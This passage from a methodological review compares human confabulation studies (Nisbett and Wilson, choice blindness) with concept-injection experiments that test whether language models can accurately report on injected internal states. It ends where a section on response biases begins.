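When people explain why they bought a coat, why they liked a colleague or how they solved a problem, they are claiming that one thing influenced another. To check that claim, an experimenter has to find out what actually influenced the person, because a sensible explanation can still be wrong.

Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation a confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many examples. They argued that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing their own thinking.

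### Stockings on a table

In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no. A second study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found that people favoured the item on the right.

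The denials are weaker evidence than they seem because the study had no comparison group for whom position made no difference. It therefore gives something like a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

Newell and Shanks raised a different objection in 2014. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that people looked at the items from left to right and held off choosing the early ones. Suppose a shopper compares each new pair with the best so far and prefers the new pair if it seems no worse. The shopper then makes every comparison on quality, and position matters only because it sets the order. "I chose it for its quality" would correctly describe the last step, but would not explain why the last pair had an advantage.

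Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies did have a comparison group. They asked 81 students to memorise word pairs and later to name a detergent, expecting the pair "ocean–moon" to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, learning the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

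A comparison group doesn't show whether a particular student was wrong about why he named Tide. If 20 out of 100 students name Tide after the cue and 10 out of 100 name it without the cue, the cue accounts for about half of the 20 answers, but we can't tell which ones. A student who says he named Tide because his mother uses it might have named it without the cue.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared totals. When asked specifically, about a third of the students said that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each expected answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The results ranged from 0, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where far more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one. With only 81 students, each estimate depends on a handful of people, so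 the percentages are rough. Even 100% wouldn't show that the reports were accurate, because the students who reported an influence might not be the ones the cue had influenced.

### A useless hint that people preferred

A 1931 experiment by Maier comes closer to a mismatched-cue control. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning.

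Maier also used a second cue, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. He showed some people this useless cue before the helpful one, the swinging cord. All of them said the useless cue had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any role. Because they accepted one cue and rejected the other, neither a habit of denying influences nor a habit of accepting them explains their reports. However, the twirling weight may have become useful once people had also seen the cord swing, since the solution required both a weight and a swing.

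Nisbett and Wilson also found that some people claimed influences that had not occurred. In one study, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

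An unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky tested more directly whether self-reports track what influences people's judgments. Sixty students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some first learned how one person had behaved. This information strongly affected the estimates for some experiments and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree in both cases.

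These studies don't measure how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Guesses from people who never received the cue

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people don't observe the causes of their choices, they explain those choices using shared beliefs about what causes what. For example, most people think that a sad passage makes a story sadder, and that the position of stockings on a table doesn't affect their quality.

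To test this, the researchers described some of the experiments to outside observers and asked what they thought would influence people. In the word-pair study, the observers' guesses were positively correlated with the students' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. Students who had read *Rabbit, Run* without the description of the crib predicted that it would have increased the story's impact, much as students who read the description had reported.

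The observers know the general situation but have no access to the participant's thoughts. If their guesses are as accurate as the participant's report, we need not assume that the participant used private information. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The corresponding observer for a language model would see only the visible text.

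The comparison can also identify accurate reports that don't depend on introspection. Earlier studies had found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could state, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different kinds of information. But their training had taught them what weights to use. Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking a stockbroker what weights a neighbouring broker used. If those answers predicted the first broker's own decisions equally well, the self-report would provide no extra information.

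*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of participants' access to their own reasons. A participant and an observer may give the same answer because they share a belief or because both guess what the experimenter wants to hear. The participant may also remember the real reason while the observer guesses it correctly.

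### Five facts about a job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows designed an experiment that could show both accurate and inaccurate reports. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts independently, so there were 32 possible combinations:

- The file described the applicant as physically attractive, or left out her appearance.
- It described her academic record as superb, or left it out.
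- It said that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or did not mention this.
- It said that she had been in a serious car accident, or did not mention one.
- The researchers told the reader that she would meet this applicant, or that she would meet a different one.

The women rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They then said how much the facts had raised or lowered each rating. Observers, who did not read the file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

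The real effect of the coffee incident on liking is the average rating from women who read about it minus the average from women who did not. Because the other four facts varied independently, their effects should balance out between the two groups. The researchers could then compare the real effect with the women's reports and the observers' predictions.

The experiment used a mismatched-cue design, in which the researchers presented several cues at once and asked about each one separately. Suppose the coffee incident lowered a woman's rating of intelligence by one point and the accident had no effect. If she says that each lowered her rating by one point, she is right about the coffee but wrong about the accident. The researchers need to ask about the accident to find out that her reports don't distinguish facts that influenced her from other facts in the file.

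If the women tend to say that every fact raised the rating, this doesn't affect the correlation between their reports and the real effects, much as a tendency to say yes cancels out in a crossed design. But they may be more willing to claim an influence for certain facts just because those facts sound more important. The observers' predictions give an estimate of this second bias.

The table gives the correlations across the five facts, as Nisbett and Wilson report them.

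| Rating | Women's reports and real effects | Women's reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The women reported very accurately what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. For the other ratings, the women's reports had little relation to the real effects, and the observers again did about as well. Nisbett and Wilson had expected accurate reports about intelligence because people share clear ideas about what indicates it.

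The researchers describe the accuracy of the other reports as "literally nil", which is too strong. Each correlation is based on only five points, one per fact. If we treat the five facts as a sample of those they could have used, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The evidence that women and observers thought alike is better, because their answers were strongly correlated for all four ratings.

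### What an average can hide

Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They objected that Nisbett and Bellows analysed averages across people in the job-applicant study, which could hide accurate individual reports. If the coffee incident made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, the average effect could be zero. The average report would then also be zero if every reader reported their own reaction correctly.

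Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found what they call clear evidence of access. Women who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) describes these correlations as small but significant.

This finding can still be explained without access. A participant who likes the applicant for some other reason will give a high rating, and may then assume that every fact in the file helped. An observer who saw her rating could make the same assumption. To rule this out, researchers have to show the observer the participant's ratings, or measure how each fact affects each person.

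Smith and Miller also argued that the theory could not be proved wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say that people lack access to their mental processes but know the contents of their minds, such as sensations, plans and what they are paying attention to. A critic might suspect that a report will be classed as being about content whenever it is accurate and about process whenever it is not. The comparison with observers is less open to this problem. Nisbett and Wilson claim that well-informed observers should predict people's weights as well as the people themselves do, and this is wrong if people consistently predict their own weights better.

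Other critics thought that participants were asked to report something nobody could know. A woman who reads only the version of a file that mentions the coffee can't compare it with one that leaves it out. Nisbett and Ross replied that the same is true in ordinary life, where we never meet two otherwise identical people, one warm and one cold. They also warned that people who judge many versions may learn about themselves by watching their own answers, as an outsider could.

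Later studies asked each person for many judgements. MacCoun describes an experiment in which White had participants rate how much they liked 32 fictitious people, each described by four pieces of information. White measured how much each kind of information affected each participant's ratings. Participants who explained their ratings immediately were significantly more accurate on three of the five traits than those who explained them a week later. When White averaged across participants, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared.

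White assumed that after a week people would have forgotten how they made the judgements and would have to rely on general beliefs. But they would also have forgotten many of their ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they remembered their reasoning or noticed a pattern in their answers.

Wright and Rip used better-informed observers. They asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges described by five factors, then to rate how desirable the features were to themselves and to the other family members. People described their own preferences significantly more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives knew them well and had just done the same task.

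This is good evidence of private knowledge, but it doesn't show that people observed themselves weighing the factors. A student may know from earlier decisions that she wants to live close to home. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people sometimes know such things about themselves better than observers do, but thought these cases were rare.

The advantage did not appear in every study. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. Afterwards, the women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the weights calculated for each influence from their records, and observers' answers were almost identical to the women's. Weiss and Brown did not manipulate these influences, so the weights were correlations and might not have shown what caused the moods. Wilson, Laser and Stone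 then asked people what predicted their mood instead of what caused it, and found much the same result.

### Handing back the wrong photograph

In all these studies, researchers had to estimate what had influenced a person's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to be certain that at least part of an explanation was false. They showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

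People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. On the other trials, they often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue the research Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

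The photograph in the person's hand is a mismatched cue, because the question "Why did you choose her?" assumes a choice the person didn't make. If someone says they liked the woman's earrings, but only the woman in the substituted photograph wears earrings, the answer cannot explain the original choice. It may still describe a real preference, because the person may like earrings in general or may start to like this face after receiving the photograph.

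Some answers might also contain a trace of the original choice. For example, a person who chose a smiling woman but received a photograph of an unsmiling one might say, "I liked her smile." That answer would fit the original choice but not the photograph the person received. To count such traces, researchers need to compare each answer with both faces.

The experiment needed trials without a swap for comparison, because hesitant or vague answers on swapped trials would mean little if people were just as hesitant and vague about their real choices. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, explanations of swapped and unswapped choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Those qualities would therefore give a listener no reason to trust one kind of explanation more than the other.

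The similarity shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is true. It doesn't prove that people also confabulate about their real choices. On an unswapped trial, "I liked her earrings" may well be the reason, and the experiment doesn't measure how often such answers are right.

Johansson told the BPS that interviews after the experiment made it unlikely that people had noticed the swaps and been too polite to mention them. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises later work in which many people still failed to notice altered choices when researchers accounted for attention, engagement with the task and social effects.

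Poor memory is harder to rule out. A person who has forgotten which face they chose will assume that the photograph in their hand is the right one. They might still have known their reason when they chose. Choice blindness therefore shows that people can invent an explanation without noticing, but not that they never had access to the original reason.

A 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues shows how much detection depends on what happens before the swap. For some choices, an expert interviewer first guided people through a careful description of how they had chosen, and they then detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can gain access to their decisions if someone helps them. But describing a choice at length probably also helps people remember the chosen face. Asking for an equally careful description of the face instead of the choice would help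 separate the two explanations.

### When people do know their reasons

Ericsson and Simon proposed in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what a person had in mind and when they report it. In their model, as MacCoun explains, people can speak aloud the information in their short-term memory. This memory is small, and new information soon replaces the old. Later, people can report only what they stored in long-term memory and can retrieve.

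On this view, students who deliberately compare the costs and locations of colleges have a good chance of reporting what mattered to them. A shopper who never thought about an item's position can't remember considering it. People who record their mood may never have thought about how much the weather affected them, so they may have nothing to recall two months later.

According to both the model and Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people can report a consideration they consciously had in mind. But Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can also observe how much it changed their decision. For example, someone may correctly remember thinking about an applicant's exam results and still be wrong about whether the results raised the rating.

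MacCoun tested whether paying attention makes people's explanations of their judgements more accurate. Participants judged 32 people from descriptions of their traits. One group thought aloud during the task, another was told to pay close attention, and a third received no special instructions. Some participants explained their judgements immediately and others a week later. MacCoun also asked observers who had seen a participant's answers to explain them, a comparison missing from White's study. Participants' reports were significantly accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the conditions. The experiment therefore did not clearly show that attention improves these reports, though it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

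In 2025, Morris and colleagues reported that people had good access to the weights they gave to different features when choosing between options. Like Wright and Rip's results, this suggests that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about people's insight into their deliberate choices.

When participants and observers are equally accurate, what the tie shows depends on how accurate they are. In the job-applicant study, observers predicted the influences on ratings of intelligence so well that even perfect access to what influenced them would hardly have given the women an advantage. The tie therefore can't show that the women lacked access. When both groups do badly, participants' reports are clearly poor, but they might have been better for influences that were easier to notice or remember.

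The mistakes that the women and the observers shared are more informative. The women's reports about liking correlated 0.89 with the observers' predictions but −0.31 with the real effects. If the women had forgotten their reasons and guessed at random, their errors should not have resembled the observers' so closely. Shared beliefs about what makes people likeable explain the resemblance much better.

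The best test uses influences that outsiders would not expect. Wright and Rip tried this in a second experiment by leading some people to rely heavily on factors that others tended to ignore. These people described how much weight they had given each factor less accurately than people who used the usual factors, as would happen if general beliefs had pulled their reports towards the expected answer. But participants whom the researchers encouraged to recall their judgements accurately were still significantly more accurate than observers. People's explanations in this experiment apparently combined private knowledge with beliefs that anyone could have applied.

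## What happens when a language model is asked about a concept that was not injected?

Researchers who study people mostly have to estimate what influenced a choice. But an experimenter who injects a concept into a language model knows on every trial which state the report should describe, and can ask about that concept or a different one.

### Lindsey's injected thoughts

Most of this research builds on an experiment Lindsey published at Anthropic in October 2025. To make a vector for "bread", for example, he gave a Claude model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. This removes what the requests have in common and leaves a vector specific to bread. He made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words.

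Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey started adding the vector just before this question and kept adding it while the model wrote its answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer succeeded if it was coherent and the model both claimed to detect a concept and named the injected one or a closely related one. If the model mentioned bread before claiming to have noticed it, the answer counted as a failure, because the model could have inferred this from its own words. The prompts in *Did I See It or Think It?* fix the order by asking for a yes or no on one line and the name of the thought on the next.

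Lindsey tried many layers and four injection strengths, with 50 trials of each combination. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models and succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, that setting was a moderate-strength injection about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed a detection in 100 sham trials.

Twenty percent of 50 trials is ten successes, so the true rate at that setting could be from about 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many settings also tends to overstate the rate. But with no false alarms in 100 sham trials, the ten successes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

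The success rate is also a minimum for the detection rate, because an answer that claimed a detection but named the wrong concept counted as a failure. Other results suggest that such answers matter. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of an injected concept. He also injected random vectors, which represent no particular concept and had to be much stronger to have any effect. At that strength, the model claimed a detection on 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

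The experiment had matching trials and sham trials but no mismatched trials. The question did not name a concept, so the only evidence that the model had identified the injected concept was the name it gave in its answer.

### Concept leakage

When a model volunteers the name of a concept, the name is weak evidence that the model identified the concept if the vector is still active as the model writes it. The vector for "oceans" makes a model more likely to write about oceans whatever the topic. Suppose the model has written "The thought is about" and "oceans" has a probability of 0.1% as the next word. If the vector raises the logit of "oceans" by 7 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probability rises to 52%.

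The model could say "yes" for any reason and then name the injected concept only because the vector makes that word more likely. *Introspection or entropy* calls this concept leakage. Requiring the model to say it detected something before it names the concept doesn't prevent this, because the vector acts on every word of the answer.

Lindsey largely accepts this about the name. He is not surprised that a model talks about the concept once it has said that it noticed something, but he thinks the noticing needs explaining. He tested whether an urge to mention the concept could also produce the "yes". In a variant of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

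A different experiment by Lindsey came closer to a mismatched cue. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector while the model read the original sentence, it more often claimed it had meant to say "bread".

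Lindsey also ran trials with a randomly chosen concept and trials with no injection, and used whichever produced fewer apologies as the baseline. Injecting the matching concept reduced apologies below this baseline, most of all in Opus 4 and 4.1, so the answer depended on which concept he injected. But the model could give this answer just by checking whether "bread" fitted its earlier activations, without recognising the concept as an injected thought. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind.

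Nobody appears to have published a later test that asks a closed model about a concept the experimenter did not inject. Outside researchers can't easily run one because they would need access to the model's activations. The direct tests so far have used open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

### Injecting "masquerades" and asking about "oceans"

Sridharan ran the most direct mismatch test and described it in the forum post *Introspection or entropy*, which comes with public code but has not been through peer review. The prompt began with Lindsey's explanation of injected thoughts. It then told the model that the researcher might have injected a thought about oceans, asked whether it had detected one, and allowed only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. There were three conditions:

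- Congruent: Sridharan injected "oceans".
- Incongruent: Sridharan injected a different concept, such as "masquerades".
- Baseline: Sridharan injected nothing.

The test used 50 concepts and 14 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Sridharan injected concepts at seven depths, from about 14% of the way through each model to the last layer, and at five strengths. The foils, the concepts injected on incongruent trials, were the five whose vectors differed most in direction from the queried concept's vector.

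Sridharan measured the log-odds of yes at the first token of the answer. In the notation used above, with the injected concept first and the queried concept second, the mismatch gap is

gap(X) = L(X, X) − average of L(Y, X) over the five foils Y

The baseline cancels out in the gap between the two conditions because both use the same question. The gap should be clearly positive if the model can tell whether the injected concept is the one in the question.

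None of the 14 models had a gap significantly different from zero. The gaps were generally small, and in most models the matching concept raised the log-odds more than the foils did for about half of the 50 concepts, as expected by chance. Sridharan concludes that the models respond to the presence of an injection and not to its content. The post also reports tests with unrelated factual questions, which suggest that injection mainly makes a model less certain of the answer it would otherwise give.

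The null result is useful evidence, but the method could have missed a real effect. Lindsey found that success peaked sharply at one depth, whereas Sridharan seems to have reduced each concept to a single number per model, which would average over all seven depths. An effect of one logit at only one depth would then average out to 0.14 logits. If the gap varied between concepts with a standard deviation of one logit, the margin of error with 50 concepts would be about ±0.28 logits, too large to reliably detect an effect of that size.

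The comparison also doesn't test every injected concept with every question, so a "masquerades" vector that pushes every answer towards "yes" could cancel a real match effect. Averaging over many concepts reduces this problem, but a few unusual vectors may have served as foils for many of the 50 concepts, and their effects would then not average out.

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* also objected in the comments to Sridharan keeping the vector active while the model answered, arguing that this adds a lot of noise unrelated to the concept. Such noise makes it harder to find a gap.

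The wording of the question may matter most. The prompt mentioned only one concept that the researcher might have injected. A model that detected something odd but could not identify it could reasonably infer that the injected thought was about oceans, and would answer "yes" whether or not it was. To test whether the model has any information about the content, the researcher would need to warn it in the prompt that the injected thought might be about something else.

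Sridharan also argues that the null result shows a failure to meet Lindsey's requirement that the causal route from state to report stay inside the model. This doesn't follow, because the measurement came from the first token of the answer, before the model had written anything from which it could infer the injection. The result only bears on what information reached the answer. Sridharan accepts that it doesn't show that open models can't introspect at all.

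### Near and distant foils

Sridharan measured the similarity of two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the answer to "Was it oceans?" depends on how much of the "oceans" direction is present. If a foil has the same length and a cosine of k with "oceans", injecting it has k times the effect of injecting "oceans", so

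gap = (1 − k) × effect of injecting "oceans"

If the foil is "seas" and has a cosine of 0.8 with "oceans", the gap would be only a fifth of the full effect. An experimenter who found no gap could not tell whether the model lacked information about the concept or had correctly registered something close to oceans. With a perpendicular foil, the gap equals the full effect. Distant foils therefore give the test its best chance of finding a difference, which makes a null result more informative than it would be with near foils.

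A positive result would be more informative if the foils were close in meaning to the injected concept. A model that detects only whether a concept is abstract could distinguish "betrayal" from "bread" without identifying either. It would need much more specific information to distinguish "bread" from "cake".

The most distant foil isn't always the best choice, because its cosine with "oceans" may be negative. If the cosine were −0.3, the gap would be 1.3 times the full effect, and almost a quarter of it would come from the foil pushing the activations away from "oceans". Adding an unrelated foil with a cosine near zero would show how much of the gap comes from the match itself.

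### Models that guess "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked an open-ended question, as Lindsey had, but scored detection and identification separately. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others. Across the layers and injection strengths tested, they ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. The rates below exclude incoherent answers.

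| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest correct identification rate at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Detections in sham trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

There were no false alarms in 30 sham trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Even that rate couldn't account for detection on half of the injection trials. In Qwen, detection was most common when Lederman and Mahowald injected at layer 30, and correct identification was most common when they injected at layer 70. If detecting a concept and naming it were a single step, the two rates should have peaked at the same layer.

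Llama needed stronger injections than Qwen. At strengths of 3 to 6, it detected fewer than 25% of injections even at the best layer. Sridharan used strengths of 3.5 to 6.0 for every model, so the injections may have been too weak for some models to detect.

When Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). The next most common wrong guess, "dog", accounted for 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When asked to "Name a word" without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so it seems to treat "apple" as a typical word. Llama gave it only 0.01%, so a general tendency to say "apple" doesn't fully explain Llama's guesses.

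Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the content of an injection should make mistakes related to that content. For example, it might guess "ice" after an injection of "snow".

The grading weakens this argument. The grading model, Claude 3 Haiku, was told to be very lenient and accept any answer with a related meaning, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow". Related guesses therefore mostly counted as correct, and the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. The argument still has some support, because one word made up three-quarters of Qwen's errors and the rate of correct identification stayed far below the rate of detection even with lenient grading.

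### Giving away the concept, and switching off the vector

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change which concept the models identified without changing whether they detected an injection. In a priming experiment, they replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." When the researchers supplied the word without injecting the concept, neither model claimed to detect an injection.

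With an injection, the visible word increased correct identification more than detection at every layer. At layer 40 of Llama, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct identification from 8.1% to 17.4%, so the share of detections that came with the right name rose from about 28% to 48%. The visible word helped the model guess what it had detected.

A model may have information of its own even if a hint helps it. A mismatched hint would test this better. If the experimenter supplied the hint "bread" but injected "blood", a model without access to the injected content should name bread about as often as when the hint and the injected concept matched, apart from any leakage.

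In another experiment, the researchers stopped adding the vector when the question ended, before Qwen wrote its answer. If Qwen needed the vector during the answer only to produce the right word, this should reduce correct names without reducing detection. When they injected at layer 50 or later, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. For these layers, leakage during the answer seems to explain many of the correct names.

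At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the vector did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Detection was most common at a layer in this range. Leakage from an active vector can't explain why Qwen still named the concept after the vector stopped, so information about the concept must have survived in some other form.

Detection and identification also differed in timing. Qwen's claim to have detected something was often clear from the first token, while wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into its answer. Correct names came after about 15 words when the researchers injected at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model tends to answer "apple" early unless the vector has enough time and strength to push it towards the right word.

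### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of detection content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something unusual happened but not what it was. They compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people know that they made a choice and then supply a plausible reason for it.

If a model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept, a null result on the mismatch test means something different. The table lists the answers that three explanations predict for the question "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?"

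| What raises the log-odds of "yes" | "Oceans" injected | "Masquerades" injected | Nothing injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a thought about oceans | yes | no | no |
| Detecting that something unusual happened | yes | yes | no |
| A shift towards "yes" on any question | yes | yes | no |

Sridharan's results rule out a strong version of the first explanation but fit the other two equally well. The mismatch gap can therefore be exactly zero in a model that reliably detects injections. Distinguishing the last two explanations requires questions unrelated to the injection. Lederman and Mahowald asked their own versions of these questions and found a considerable bias towards "yes" at many layers, though first-person detection remained higher at some of them.

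Even real detection may not be specific to injected activations. Singh and colleagues also ran a two-option version of Lindsey's question with a "gaslight" setting to test whether manipulating the prompt could produce the same answers.

### Removing the vector before asking

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then removed it before adding the question. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The injection could therefore influence the answer only through these stored results.

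The model's written answers initially gave no sign of the injection. With an accurate description of the experiment, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The researchers also examined the model's predictions at earlier layers using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step of turning activations into word probabilities to an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Predictions with and without an injection began to differ around layer 48, although the researchers had injected only in layers 21 to 42. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached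 100%, and it fell sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers.

### Recovering one concept out of nine

To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and asked for the number of the concept they had injected. They shuffled the list between repetitions so that a preference for a particular number could not produce the right answer. Then they read the probabilities of the digits at layer 62, discarded the "no injection" option and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

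The result is a table with a row for each injected concept and a column for each guess. It works like a set of mismatched trials because it shows how often the model picks "death" after an injection of death and after an injection of each of the other eight concepts. Discarding "no injection" makes the measure close to a forced choice.

They summarised the table by its mutual information, which measures how much the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the guess:

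mutual information = H(guess) − H(guess, given the injected concept)

H is uncertainty in bits. If the guesses are the same whatever the researchers inject, the mutual information is zero. If every guess is right, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

With the accurate description, mutual information was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document about introspection. The highest value among 24 combinations of prompt and document was 1.66 bits, about enough to pick one of three equally likely options. In that combination, the model recovered programming (99.9%), death (89%) and truth (86%) well but never cats or bread.

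A high recovery rate can be misleading if the model often makes the same guess anyway. With the accurate description and the document about introspection, the model picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when programming was injected, but also about 36% of the time when one of the other concepts was injected. The model specialises in writing code, so "programming" may be a default guess, like "apple". A guess of "love" was more informative, because the model picked it 39% of the time when love was injected and less than 1% of the time otherwise. Averaged over all nine concepts, the model gave the right concept a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

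Control questions tested whether injection disturbed all answers. With the accurate description, injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. The shift was at most 8 points on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but up to 25.8 points on four questions that the model often gets wrong, including whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the question about injection was 39.1 points, though with some documents those four questions shifted more than the question about injection did. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on average. A general disturbance therefore explains some of the "yes" answers, but it can't explain why the guesses depended on the concept.

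### Does a recovered concept count as a report?

Lederman and Mahowald object that steering could raise the probability of the right concept without the model recognizing anything. Removing the vector before the question stops it from acting directly on the answer, but the stored results still carry its effects. They think the recovery table shows that these effects persist, but not that the model has access to them as facts about its own state.

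Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study shows the same difficulty in people. If the experimenter had given the students a list of detergents, their choices would have been evidence of which pairs they had learned, even though they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that their model had to produce a digit from a shuffled list, so a tendency to write "death" wouldn't have produced the right answer. This rules out the simplest form of leakage. But when the model reads "death" in the list, that item may match the stored trace better than the others do, and the model can then give its number. The researchers accept this limit. They describe their result as concept-specific reporting of an intervention, and say that a content-free detection signal and a persisting trace of the concept could together produce everything they found.

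It is still unclear whether detection and recovery depend on each other. Across the 24 combinations, prompts that improved detection in the 32B model also tended to improve recovery (correlation 0.68), which suggests a shared ability. But recovery was best with a prompt under which detection was at chance, and two larger models showed no significant correlation.

Changing the question could help distinguish a trace of the injection from a report of it. After the same injection, the experimenter could show the model the same shuffled list and ask for the number of any item, without mentioning injections. If the model picked the injected concept just as often, its original answers would be no better evidence of introspection than the students' choice of detergent. If it favored that concept only when asked what the researcher had injected, the trace would be affecting its answers to that question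 in particular.

Sridharan's null result is compatible with the recovery table. Sridharan asked a yes/no question and averaged over many settings, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to choose between concepts, read its predictions before the last layers and tried many prompts. GY similarly did better with static targets in forced choice than in yes/no answers. A model may likewise have information about the injected concept that helps it choose from a list but has little effect on whether it says "yes".

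## Which response biases of language models can fake or hide a result?

A response bias is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the internal state. Experimenters who study people usually assume that this bias is the same with and without a cue, so they can estimate it from the "yes" answers on sham trials. This assumption can fail for a language model, because an injection may itself make the model more likely to say "yes". Suppose a model never says "yes" on sham trials, but an injection pushes it towards "yes" on every question. The hit rate rises while the false-alarm rate stays at zero, so the measured sensitivity (d') is large even though the model has detected nothing. Other biases can hide information that the model has.

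### An injection that pushes every answer towards "yes"

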